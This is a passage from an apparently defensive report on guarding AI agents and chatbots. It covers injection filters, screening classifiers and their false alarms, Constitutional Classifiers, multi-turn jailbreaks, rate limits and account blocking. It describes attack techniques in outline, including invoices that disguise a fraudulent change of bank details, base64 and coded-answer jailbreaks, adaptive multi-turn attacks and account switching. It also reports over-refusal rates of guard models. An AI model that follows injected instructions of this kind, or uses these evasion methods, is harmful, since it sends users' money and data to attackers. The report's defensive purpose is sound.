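Later tests confirm that delimiters are weak. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes simulated banking, travel and office agents to planted commands, delimiters reduced the success rate of one strong fixed attack on GPT-4o from 42.2% to 32.1%, and adaptive attacks got past them almost every time. That test did not include datamarking or encoding, so its results don't show how well those methods work. Datamarking adds little enough overhead to be worth using on prose, but it is awkward for program code, where spaces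 and symbols have their own meaning.

### A second model that deletes instructions

PromptArmor and DataFilter use a language model to find injected instructions in the input, delete them and pass on the rest. If this works, the service can still process an invoice that contained an injection, whereas a detector that blocks the whole document would stop the job.

In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prompted an ordinary model, without special training, to say whether a piece of data contained a prompt injection and, if so, to copy out the injected words. A program then finds those words in the original and deletes them, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation. They tested it on 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo, with an agent running on GPT-4.1. The attacker had four fixed attacks for each goal and needed only one to succeed. The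 attacker succeeded in 54.5% of cases without a defence and in none with GPT-4.1 as the filter. The same model that followed many injections as an agent found nearly all of them when asked to look for them.

The filter has to be a capable model. With GPT-3.5 as the filter, 6.8% of attacks succeeded, and the model wrongly flagged 11.2% of clean tool results. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 63% of clean results. When allowed to reason first, it missed 76% of contaminated ones. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family made almost no errors.

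DataFilter is a smaller model trained only to remove injected instructions from data. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 8 billion parameters, starting from about 19,000 examples of an instruction with accompanying data. They gave it each example clean and with three kinds of simulated injection, and trained it to output only the clean data. The filter also receives the user's request. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded against an early version that did not receive the request, but that version also deleted harmless instructions, which an office assistant needs to work through a to-do list.

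Wang and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo using a GPT-4o agent. PromptArmor's code was not available, so they wrote their own version and changed its prompt.

| Defence | Attack success, strongest of four fixed attacks | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 81.4% |
| Delimiters | 32.1% | 77.3% |
| PromptArmor (reproduced) | 2.5% | 72.2% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 79.4% |

The loss of nine percentage points with PromptArmor seems inconsistent with Shi and colleagues' result, in which the GPT-4.1 filter wrongly flagged only 0.56% of clean tool results. Part of the gap may arise because they counted errors per tool result, not per task. If an agent makes ten tool calls per task, an error rate of 0.56% per call would produce at least one false alarm in about 5% of tasks. The changed prompt may explain some of the rest. Shi and colleagues did not report clean utility, so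 a company considering PromptArmor should measure it on its own documents.

DataFilter also performed worse in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested it with a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, on three of AgentDojo's four settings. A fixed attack that succeeded 0.2% of the time in Wang and colleagues' test succeeded 12.6% of the time in this one, still far below the roughly 59% against the undefended agent. Adaptive attacks succeed far more often, reaching 83% in Wang and colleagues' hardest test.

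DataFilter rewrites the whole text, so it could in principle alter a figure in an invoice. Early versions sometimes invented an ending for a passage after deleting an injection, so the training set includes abruptly cut texts to discourage this. PromptArmor only deletes text, but its flexible matching could remove harmless text between the words it is looking for. Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter adds roughly half a second and less than a twentieth of a cent to a task. PromptArmor needs an extra call to a capable model for every piece of untrusted data.

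### Commands that look like data

These filters miss the invoice that only states where the auditor receives payment records, because it has no hidden characters, forbidden phrases or imperative sentences.

Ma and colleagues give a similar example. A user asks a banking agent to pay a bill, and the attacker controls part of the bill's text. In the fixed version, that text is a message telling the AI assistant to make a transfer first. PIGuard, a filter that scores each sentence and removes suspicious ones, deletes nearly all of it. In the rewritten version, the text is laid out like the rest of the bill, with a small fee, an account number and a notice that the payment destination has changed. PIGuard leaves this text unchanged, and the agent pays the attacker.

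The attacker does not need to supply a command here, because the clerk has already asked for the bill to be paid, and the payment details come from the bill. A filter strict enough to delete the notice would also delete it from honest invoices, since suppliers do change banks. A filter that also takes the user's request as input, as DataFilter does, may not help either, because the account number is relevant to that request. Wang and colleagues found that some of the injections that got past their filter were worded as a necessary step of the user's task.

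Such attacks succeed more often when the user lets the document decide what the agent should do. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user's request specified. With PIGuard in place and GPT-4o-mini as the agent, their adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had named both the action and its details, and in 54.2% where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from only four tasks, but the undefended agent showed the same pattern. A clerk who asks the assistant to "deal with today's invoices" therefore takes a bigger risk than one who asks it to pay a named supplier a stated amount.

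A fraudulent change of bank details can be worded identically to a genuine one. To tell them apart, the company has to look outside the invoice, for example by comparing the account number with its own records or by ringing the supplier on a number it already has.

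## Classifiers that screen prompts and documents

A screening classifier flags suspicious text without changing it, and the application then refuses the text, drops it, sends it to a person for review or only logs it. Classifiers are among the easiest controls to adopt because a company can add one without changing the model or the agent's tools. A good one also detects hostile wordings that no deny-list contains. But every classifier flags some harmless text, and in a busy service even a small error rate can stop thousands of ordinary requests a day.

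### Training and thresholds

Developers train a classifier on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) took attacks from three public collections and harmless requests from four others, and had a language model write variations of both. The harmless examples need as much care as the attacks, because if every training text about drugs is an attack, the classifier may learn to flag the subject itself. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, a report on their own small classifier for Russian and English, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) therefore paired harmful examples with harmless ones from the same field where they could, for example matching drugs with pharmacology.

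The classifier can be an encoder, which is a small model that reads a text and outputs a score, or a generative language model that answers with a label. PIGuard and the main detectors from the security firm Protect AI are encoders with 184 million parameters. Meta's Llama Guard is generative and has up to 12 billion. Developers can also get a score from a generative classifier by comparing how likely it is to write "safe" or "unsafe" as its next word.

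Many encoders process only 512 tokens at a time, which is a few hundred words. Some detectors split a longer document into pieces and take the highest score, but others discard everything past the limit. Those would miss a hostile sentence on the third page of a contract, however well they were trained.

The company blocks or reports any text that scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured this trade-off for PIGuard on a test built from AgentDojo. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught about 74% of the injected tool results but also flagged 20% of the harmless ones. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless results, it caught 2.1% of the injected ones.

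A threshold that suits one version of a classifier may not suit the next. Shire and Kim trained the same encoder five times, changing only the random starting point, and picked the best threshold each time on a separate set of examples. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 on a scale from 0 to 1. A company that updates its classifier should choose the threshold again each time.

### Injected instructions and harmful requests

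PIGuard, Meta's Prompt Guard and Protect AI's detectors look for text meant to take control of a model. Llama Guard and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers look for harmful subject matter, such as weapons. A company that uses only the first type may miss a polite question about making a weapon, and one that uses only the second may miss an invoice that asks for payment records.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) compares published results for both types of classifier on harmful requests. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of alerts that are correct, on a scale of 0 to 100. On one public test set, Llama Guard 3 scored 77.3 and the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 scored 8.5. Prompt Guard is designed for a different task, so its low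 score isn't a defect, but it would be a serious problem for a retailer that installed it to keep a chatbot from discussing weapons.

Many jailbreaks combine wording meant to take over the model with a request for harmful content. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on ten types of jailbreak. Prompt Guard caught every jailbreak built on two well-known role-play scripts but none of those written in base64. Llama Guard 4, which also checked the model's replies, caught all of the base64 jailbreaks but only 49% and 65% of those built on the two scripts. On a varied public collection of jailbreaks, Prompt Guard caught 44% and Llama Guard 4 caught 54%.

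### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day and 100 of them are hostile. If its classifier detects 95% of hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it raises 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones each day, so under 1% of its alerts are real.

More generally, if a share *p* of requests is hostile, and the classifier catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alerts that are real is

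*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When attacks are rare, the false positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. In this example, perfect detection would add only five true alerts a day, while lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false alerts. For half the alerts to be real, the classifier could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

If the company blocks every request the classifier flags, it rejects 9,999 harmless ones a day. If staff instead spend a minute reviewing each alert, they need 168 hours a day, or a full shift for 21 people. A single flag is also weak grounds for blocking an account.

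A larger share of alerts are true when attacks are more common. If a campaign made 10,000 of the million requests hostile, the same classifier would raise 9,500 true alerts and 9,900 false ones, so nearly half would be true.

Published scores can hide the problem because many test sets are about half attacks. This classifier would have an F1 score of 97 on a test with equal numbers of hostile and harmless requests, but only about 2 on the day's traffic in the first example.

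### False alarms on harmless text

Liu compared 15 openly available detectors on the kind of text agents read. For harmless examples, he ran the correct tool calls for each AgentDojo task with no attack present and recorded the results, so any flag on them was a false alarm. He did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. He then planted attacks from public benchmarks and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless text. The last column of the table comes from BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and programming advice with planted commands.

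| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged (default threshold) | AgentDojo tasks stopped (default threshold) | Injections caught, AgentDojo (1% false positives) | Injections caught, τ-bench (1% false positives) | Injections caught, BIPIA (1% false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
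| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of its tool results, and the AgentDojo tasks had an average of 3.5 results each. PIGuard classified a message confirming a changed password as an attack with complete confidence. An agent that drops flagged results would have failed that task even though there was no attacker.

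The results vary too much for a company to choose a detector by one benchmark. PIGuard came first on BIPIA and close to last on AgentDojo. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to raise many on the other, but false alarms on ordinary prose poorly predicted those on agent benchmarks. Protect AI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails, compared with 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results. The accounts department should therefore test a detector on the records its invoice assistant retrieves.

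Liu's detection figures are upper bounds because he used only fixed attacks. His false positive rates do not depend on an attacker, but they come from simulated tools. He did not test the cloud platforms' own classifiers.

Detectors are especially likely to flag text about security. One of Shire and Kim's detectors had an F1 score above 98 in an ordinary test, yet wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts they had collected from public sources. They tried every threshold on three detectors of their own, with five training runs each, and found none that kept F1 at 95 or more while flagging at most 10% of these prompts. They chose the prompts to be difficult, so a retailer's chatbot should have a much lower false-positive rate, but an assistant that helps a company's security staff might not.

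Measurements on real traffic are rarer. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a family of classifiers for text and images, reports that different versions blocked an average of 3.69 to 5.05% of harmless text queries. At those rates, a service that receives a million harmless text queries a day would block at least 36,900 of them. For harmless queries with images, the rate was only 0.11 to 0.60%.

Some users would have received a refusal even without a guard model. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an unprotected model refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts, and the same model combined with a guard model failed to answer 26%. A company should measure the combined rate because it makes no difference to the user which of the two refused.

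Different tests can also give opposite impressions of how often a classifier blocks harmless content. *TRACE* (2026) found that Google's ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked harmless content far more often than they missed harmful content. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), ShieldGemma had no false positives on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words common in injections. The results differ because ShieldGemma screens for harmful subjects, while NotInject tests whether classifiers wrongly flag injection-related words. A low false positive rate on NotInject is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will allow harmless questions about sensitive subjects, such as a pharmacist's question about overdoses.

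### Why detectors learn surface features

Training rewards a classifier for correct labels, whatever clues it uses. If a phrase appears in 90% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless texts in a balanced training set, a rule that looks only for that phrase will label 94.5% of the examples correctly. The classifier can therefore score well in training without learning anything about what the writer wants. In service, it may flag a customer who writes "please ignore my previous message" and miss a fraudster who avoids the usual words.

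In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for this shortcut by comparing false refusal rates on two sets of harmless prompts: about 4,000 standard prompts, and 113 that each contained three words typical of attacks. The rate rose from 13.8% to 53.9% for Protect AI v2 and from 9.1% to 58.5% for Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, but only from 7.4% to 11.5% for Prompt Guard 2.

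The two groups of prompts could differ in other ways, so Li and colleagues also deleted the trigger words from the 113 prompts and ran them again. The false-alarm rate fell to 23.8% for Protect AI v2, 1.7% for Prompt Guard 2 and 47.7% for Lakera Guard. The trigger words contribute to the false alarms but explain only a small part of Lakera Guard's, so something else in those prompts, perhaps their topic or phrasing, must account for the rest.

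Li and colleagues found two other shortcuts in language models that developers had fine-tuned to resist injection. These models do the user's task themselves, so the findings are only indirect evidence about separate classifiers. The first shortcut was relying on position, since the attack often comes late in the prompt in these defences' training data. When the researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt, a defended version of Llama 3 refused the second question up to 90% of the time, compared with 4% for the undefended model. The second shortcut was relying on subject matter, and the defended models lost accuracy on subjects far from their training data.

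A classifier's results may also depend on the form of the text it was trained on. PIGuard, which was designed to reduce false alarms from trigger words, had 1,116 examples from BIPIA in its training data, which helps explain its 95.1% on that benchmark. The training data did not include the attacks in Liu's main BIPIA test, but it did include the same types of surrounding emails and tables. PIGuard had also been trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool results, it caught 52.1% of those it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others, so familiarity with the wording gave it no advantage. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, had been trained on instructions planted in documents and tool results.

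A simple format change can reduce false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% at the default threshold, with almost no change in detection. Even with this change, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of injections at a strict threshold.

Developers can also add harmless examples that look like attacks to the training data. Shire and Kim found that this nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written to the same guidelines as the added examples, but many remained on security-related prompts from public sources. Oblakov and colleagues trained on harmless text with the same disguises as their attacks, including Russian typed with the wrong keyboard layout, which can happen when someone forgets to switch keyboards. Their classifier still flagged 26.2% of harmless requests typed that way, compared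 with 1.6% of clean ones.

### Security and delay in jailbreak guardrails

In *SoK*, a review of research on jailbreak guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared 13 configurations on security, computing overhead and false positives. They ran nine attacks against the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and counted an attack as successful only if it got past the guardrail and produced a fully harmful answer. On average, 23.7% of attacks succeeded without a guardrail. The best configuration, a version of GuardReasoner that writes out its reasoning about a prompt before judging it, reduced this to 13.5%. Prompt Guard reduced it to 16.3%, and Llama Guard reduced it only to 22.7% when screening prompts.

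These averages reflect the model's own refusals as well as the guardrails' blocking. Llama Guard let through 70.4% of the jailbreak prompts and Prompt Guard let through 59.7%, but Llama 3 refused most of them. Prompt Guard stopped all 1,000 jailbreaks collected from real users but none of the 315 harmful requests in Bengali. If a company used the same guardrail with a model that refuses less often, more of the attacks that get past the guardrail would probably succeed.

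Most configurations added no more than half a second of delay, and Prompt Guard, Llama Guard and SelfDefend added almost none. GuardReasoner was among the slowest and used the most memory. Screening the prompt was generally faster than screening the answer, because a finished answer can't be checked until the model has written it. A prompt screen can save time overall when it stops a request before the model starts writing.

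Protection often came with more false alarms. The version of SelfDefend that asks directly whether a prompt is harmful wrongly flagged 22.1% of the prompts from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Wang, Ji and colleagues also combined their measures into one ranking, which Prompt Guard led because it is light and fast. That ranking gives memory use as much weight as attack success, so the separate figures are more useful to a company with plenty of computing power.

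Newer classifiers are fast enough that delay need not be the deciding factor. Oblakov and colleagues timed 15 models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and found median delays of 14 to 243 milliseconds. Their own model was the fastest at 14 milliseconds, but it took 33 with different server settings, so a vendor's figure may not hold on a customer's machines. Classifiers that write out their reasoning are slower. Islam and colleagues trained a classifier to do similar reasoning internally, and it ran 19.4 times as fast as the version that wrote its reasoning out.

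### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get detailed answers to nearly any question in a dangerous field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the developers generated training data from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts advice on acquiring controlled chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote questions and answers for each category. The developers then varied these by translating and paraphrasing them or adding known jailbreak techniques. To cover a new danger, they change the list and generate new training data.

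One classifier screens the prompt. Another scores the answer after every token, using everything written so far, and stops the answer if the score exceeds a set threshold. It is trained to predict from each partial answer whether the complete answer will be harmful. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears, although a false alarm may cut it off partway.

Anthropic invited 405 people to a red-team exercise, and about 183 actively took part. It gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, though nine contained more than six such answers.

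The prototype was far too strict to use, refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot. The exercise showed that classifiers could resist determined attackers, but not that they could do so without refusing too many requests.

Sharma and colleagues made a practical version by using smaller models, listing many more permitted subjects and choosing thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. This version covered only chemical weapons, and in automated tests it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5%. It needed 23.7% more computing power and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That increase is a rough figure because it amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The refusal rate rose more for people asking about chemistry. Wider protection also brings more false positives.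 With a constitution covering all four kinds of weapon, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74%.

Human attackers did not target this practical version in the exercise. Later testing found weaknesses in the same general design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scattered a request among harmless-looking text, and others that made the model answer in coded language. A classifier that reads only the answer may fail to flag a coded answer, so the researchers built an *exchange classifier*, which assesses the answer together with the prompt.

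The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues had a cheaper classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe that reads the main model's activations. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system then combines both scores. A flag from the probe leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe.

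| System | Computing cost relative to the older pair | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A vulnerability counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The saving in computing is large and clear, but the improvement in security is less certain because the counts are small and the red-team rules and protected models changed between rounds. If the final version were no better than the older pair, attackers would find an average of about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but would still find one or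 none about 12% of the time.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with Sharma and colleagues' 0.38%. But they also report a rate of 0.073% for the older pair of classifiers, so the new design probably explains only a small part of the drop from 0.38%. A rate of 0.05% is still low for a working service. In the example with a million requests a day, it would mean 500 refusals in total, including any correct ones.

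No participant in the final round, which lasted an estimated 1,736 hours, found a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme had found some against the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Most companies would have to rely on their model's provider for the final design, because a customer who rents a model over the internet cannot read its activations. The design also covers only a few catastrophic subjects and would not stop malicious instructions hidden in an invoice.

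### Intent spread over a conversation

A classifier that reads one message at a time, as Google's Model Armor does, cannot detect a pattern spread across several messages. For example, a visitor to a retailer's chatbot might ask what proof a refund requires, then what refund amount triggers a manager's check, and then for help wording a complaint about a missing parcel. Honest customers make each of these requests, but together they may be preparation for fraud. Lowering the classifier's threshold doesn't help, because it still doesn't see the other messages.

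Wang, Ji and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that build up over several messages, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. ActorAttack used 600 prepared prompts. Llama Guard let 96.7% of them through when it screened only prompts, and Prompt Guard let 99.5% through. X-Teaming uses several language models to plan a conversation and revise it as the target responds. It succeeded in 91% of cases against the unprotected model.

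Giving the classifier the conversation history was not enough to stop multi-turn attacks. Three guardrails that used this history still let X-Teaming succeed in 95 to 96% of cases. This is partly because the attack adapts, so the result does not isolate the effect of a long conversation. On the prepared ActorAttack prompts, the same three guardrails reduced the success rate from 22.7% for the model alone to between 10.7 and 22.3%. A classifier that receives every message can still miss the connection between them, particularly if most of its training examples were single prompts.

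Reading the history also takes more computing. If a classifier rereads the whole conversation each time a user writes, it processes 210 messages over 20 turns instead of 20, not counting the chatbot's replies. Storing earlier calculations avoids most of this work, and Cunningham and colleagues rely on it for their exchange classifier. A company can also keep a running count of each user's suspicious messages, which takes almost no extra computing but includes the classifier's false alarms.

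## Rate limits and blocking of repeat attackers

An attacker whose first message fails can try again. Rate limits apply to everyone's use of the service, while attempt limits count only messages that a classifier has flagged. Either can stop an attack that no classifier would have detected, if the attacker reaches the limit before finding a message that works.

### Caps on requests, tokens and spending

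A cap on requests is the simplest kind of rate limit, but it treats a one-line question and a hundred-page contract alike. A cap on tokens tracks computing use more closely, and a cap on spending protects the budget directly. Providers often combine these caps. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* describes per-minute limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens, and a customer who exceeds any of them gets an error message with a waiting time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* also lists a monthly spending cap for the standard usage tiers.

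Anthropic's limits apply to the customer's whole organisation. If the retailer's chatbot runs on another company's model with limits like these, one visitor could use up the allowance that all visitors share, so the retailer needs to set its own limit for each visitor.

The simplest way to enforce a limit is a fixed window. With a limit of 20 requests a minute, the software counts each user's requests and resets the count when a new minute starts. A user can then send 40 requests within a few seconds, 20 just before the reset and 20 just after it.

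A token bucket avoids this jump. Each user has a bucket that holds up to *B* tokens (here, permits rather than pieces of words) and refills at a steady rate of *r* per second. Every request uses one permit, and a user whose bucket is empty must wait. In any period of *t* seconds, a user can send at most *B* + *rt* requests. With a bucket of five permits and one new permit every three seconds, the limit is 25 requests in any minute. Anthropic uses this method and warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request per second.

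Anthropic says its rate limits are meant to prevent accidental overspending and share resources fairly. A limit that does this can still let an attacker send many requests, since 20 a minute is 28,800 a day. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, allowed one automated jailbreak method 9,600 queries per forbidden request and another method 250,000. At 20 a minute, a single account could send 9,600 queries in eight hours and 250,000 in under nine days. Twenty accounts, each at that rate, could send 250,000 in about ten hours.

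Daily caps restrict such attacks much more. If hardly any of the retailer's customers send more than 50 messages a day, a cap at that level would affect few of them and stretch 9,600 queries on one account to 192 days. It would do less against a skilled person who needs only a few dozen tries.

### The chance that one of many tries works

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

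1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

For *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in 10 tries, compared with 63% in 100. A rate limit lowers the number of tries *k* in a given period but doesn't change *p*, so it only delays a patient attacker.

The formula also assumes that every forbidden request is equally hard to get answered. If half of an attacker's requests succeed on 2% of tries and the other half never do, the average is still 1%, but after 100 tries at each, the attacker has an answer to only about 43% of them. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) fitted −log(ASR) = *aN*⁻ᵇ to measured results, where ASR is the attack success rate after *N* random variations of a request, but *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) found that success does not follow a clean power law.

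A published jailbreak rate therefore means little unless the number of tries is also reported. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that if an attack gets five tries, testers also send the unaltered request five times, because some of the apparent success may come from repetition alone.

### Blocking after repeated flags

An attempt limit reduces the number of tries much more than an ordinary rate limit, but only if the classifier flags some of the failures. Let *d* be the chance that it flags a failed try, and let *f* be the number of flags that triggers a block. Each try then ends in one of three ways. It succeeds with probability *p*, fails and draws a flag with probability (1 − *p*)*d*, or fails unnoticed. Unnoticed failures change nothing, so the outcome depends on whether a success comes before the *f*th flag. The chance that it does is

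1 − [(1 − *p*)*d* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)]*ᶠ*.

With *p* = 1%, *d* = 50% and *f* = 3, an attacker succeeds on only 5.8% of accounts because the block comes after about six tries on average. An attacker who opens 20 accounts gets well over 100 tries and has about a 70% chance of at least one success.

Ordinary users get flagged too. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, about 8% of users who send 100 harmless prompts will collect at least three flags. The company can allow more flags before blocking a user, but that also gives attackers more attempts.

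| Flags before a block | Attacker succeeds, one account | Attacker succeeds, 20 accounts | Ordinary users blocked within 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 33% | 63% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 55% | 26% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 70% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 86% | 0.3% |

In this example, five flags seem better than three. The attacker's chance of success per account rises by less than four percentage points, while the share of ordinary users blocked falls by more than 95%. A better classifier would help more than either setting. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about one user in 6,700 would collect three flags in 100 prompts.

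Flags can also expire. If the count returns to zero each day, a customer who sends 20 prompts a day has a 0.1% chance of being blocked each day, or 0.5% over the five days it takes to send 100 prompts. But an attacker who knows the rule can stop after two flags each day. That allows about four tries a day, or about 100 tries on one account in 25 days.

The formula is optimistic in some respects. Attackers apply what they learn from failures to their next account, so *p* should rise over time. They may also find wording that the classifier rarely flags. If that cut *d* from 50% to 10%, the chance of success per account would rise from 5.8% to 25%. The estimate for ordinary users assumes that false alarms occur at random, but people who write about security or chemistry every day are likely to trigger more of them. The service might then block fewer people, but it would block the same ones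 repeatedly.

### The Gandalf experiment

The best data on repeated attempts by people come from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. Lakera, the security company that sells Lakera Guard, runs the game. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) uses 279,675 prompts from about 15,400 players in October and November 2024. Winning requires the correct password, so nobody had to judge whether an attack had worked.

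The researchers randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) and one of three applications: a general chatbot, a summariser, or a chatbot that discusses only wizards. Players first faced no defence, then a short instruction to keep the password secret, then three stronger defences in random order, and finally a combination of these.

Pfister and colleagues treat a player's whole series of prompts at one level as a *session*, and describe it by two values. *N* is the number of prompts, and *B* is 1 if the defence blocked the session and 0 if it did not. For an attacker, *B* = 1 means that every attack failed. For an ordinary user, it means that the defence got in the way of legitimate work. This gives them two measures:

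- The *attacker failure rate* is the share of attackers' sessions with no successful attack. If every session had only one prompt, it would equal one minus the attack success rate.
- The *session completion rate* is the share of ordinary users' sessions that the defence does not block.

To compare defences, they combine security *Q* and usefulness to ordinary users *R* in one score,

*V* = (1 − λ)*Q* + λ*R*,

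using the attacker failure rate for *Q* and the session completion rate for *R*. The weight λ runs from 0, where only security counts, to 1, where only usefulness does. Suppose a strict defence defeats 90% of attackers and lets 70% of users finish, while a looser one defeats 75% and lets 95% finish. At λ = 0.4 the strict defence scores 0.82 and the looser one 0.83. At λ = 0.2 the strict one wins, by 0.86 to 0.79. The formula cannot tell a company which λ to use, but it makes the company state how much a blocked customer matters.

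The results for GPT-4 as a general chatbot show how long people kept trying. To measure false positives, the researchers used 1,000 general prompts and 60 harmless ones they wrote to resemble attacks, such as a question about how to protect a password.

| Defence | Attacker failure rate | Average attacks per successful attacker | General prompts wrongly blocked | Attack-like prompts wrongly blocked |
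|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 20% | 4.7 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Search for forbidden words | 43% | 16.4 | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| Second model checks the exchange | 39% | 13.9 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Long, detailed instruction | 93% | 33.9 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Combination | 78% | 86.6 | 1.9% | 26.3% |

The combination looks weaker than the long instruction alone because only players who had beaten the three stronger defences reached it. Its failure rate is also uncertain, because the paper's figures of 78 to 100% for the three models are hard to reconcile with its separate report that 2.9% of those who faced the combination in the general chatbot beat it. The table is not a fair ranking of methods, since the researchers put more work into the long instruction than into the checking model.

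Successful attackers needed an average of 87 prompts against the combination. A limit of 20 requests a minute would allow that many in under five minutes, but a limit on attempts would have many chances to block the attacker before then.

To estimate how much an attempt limit would help, Pfister and colleagues selected sessions in which the winning prompt had got past every filter. They reran all the earlier prompts from those sessions through the filters and counted the flags. Blocking the session after three flags from the combined defence would have stopped 75% of these attacks.

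This result is calculated from recorded games in which no player faced the limit. Players who knew about it might have worded their early attempts more carefully or started a new session. The 75% also applies only to attacks that the filters had missed, in a password game played against models that are now old.

The effect on ordinary users is even less certain, because the researchers had no real conversations to test. They built artificial sessions as long as the attackers' by assuming that each prompt is flagged independently. By the same method, a ten-prompt session with GPT-4 and the combined defence would reach three flags less than 0.1% of the time with general prompts, but about half the time with attack-like ones. With the attack-like prompts and λ set to 0.4, the best limit was two flags. A retailer could reasonably use a strict limit, but the same limit would lock out many staff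 at a company whose chatbot answers questions about passwords and encryption.

The session completion rate counts only blocks, so it misses some harm to users, such as shorter answers. With the long instruction, GPT-4's median answer to harmless prompts was about 85% as long as it was without a defence.

### Attackers with more than one account

An attempt limit has to be tied to something, such as an account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges that an account-based defence fails if an attacker keeps switching accounts, but notes that each new account takes effort and may need another payment method or identity check. Frequent switching may also look suspicious. In the example with three flags, an attacker needs about 17 accounts on average for one successful jailbreak. If each account costs $10 to set up, that success costs about $170, which would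 deter a casual attacker but not an organised criminal.

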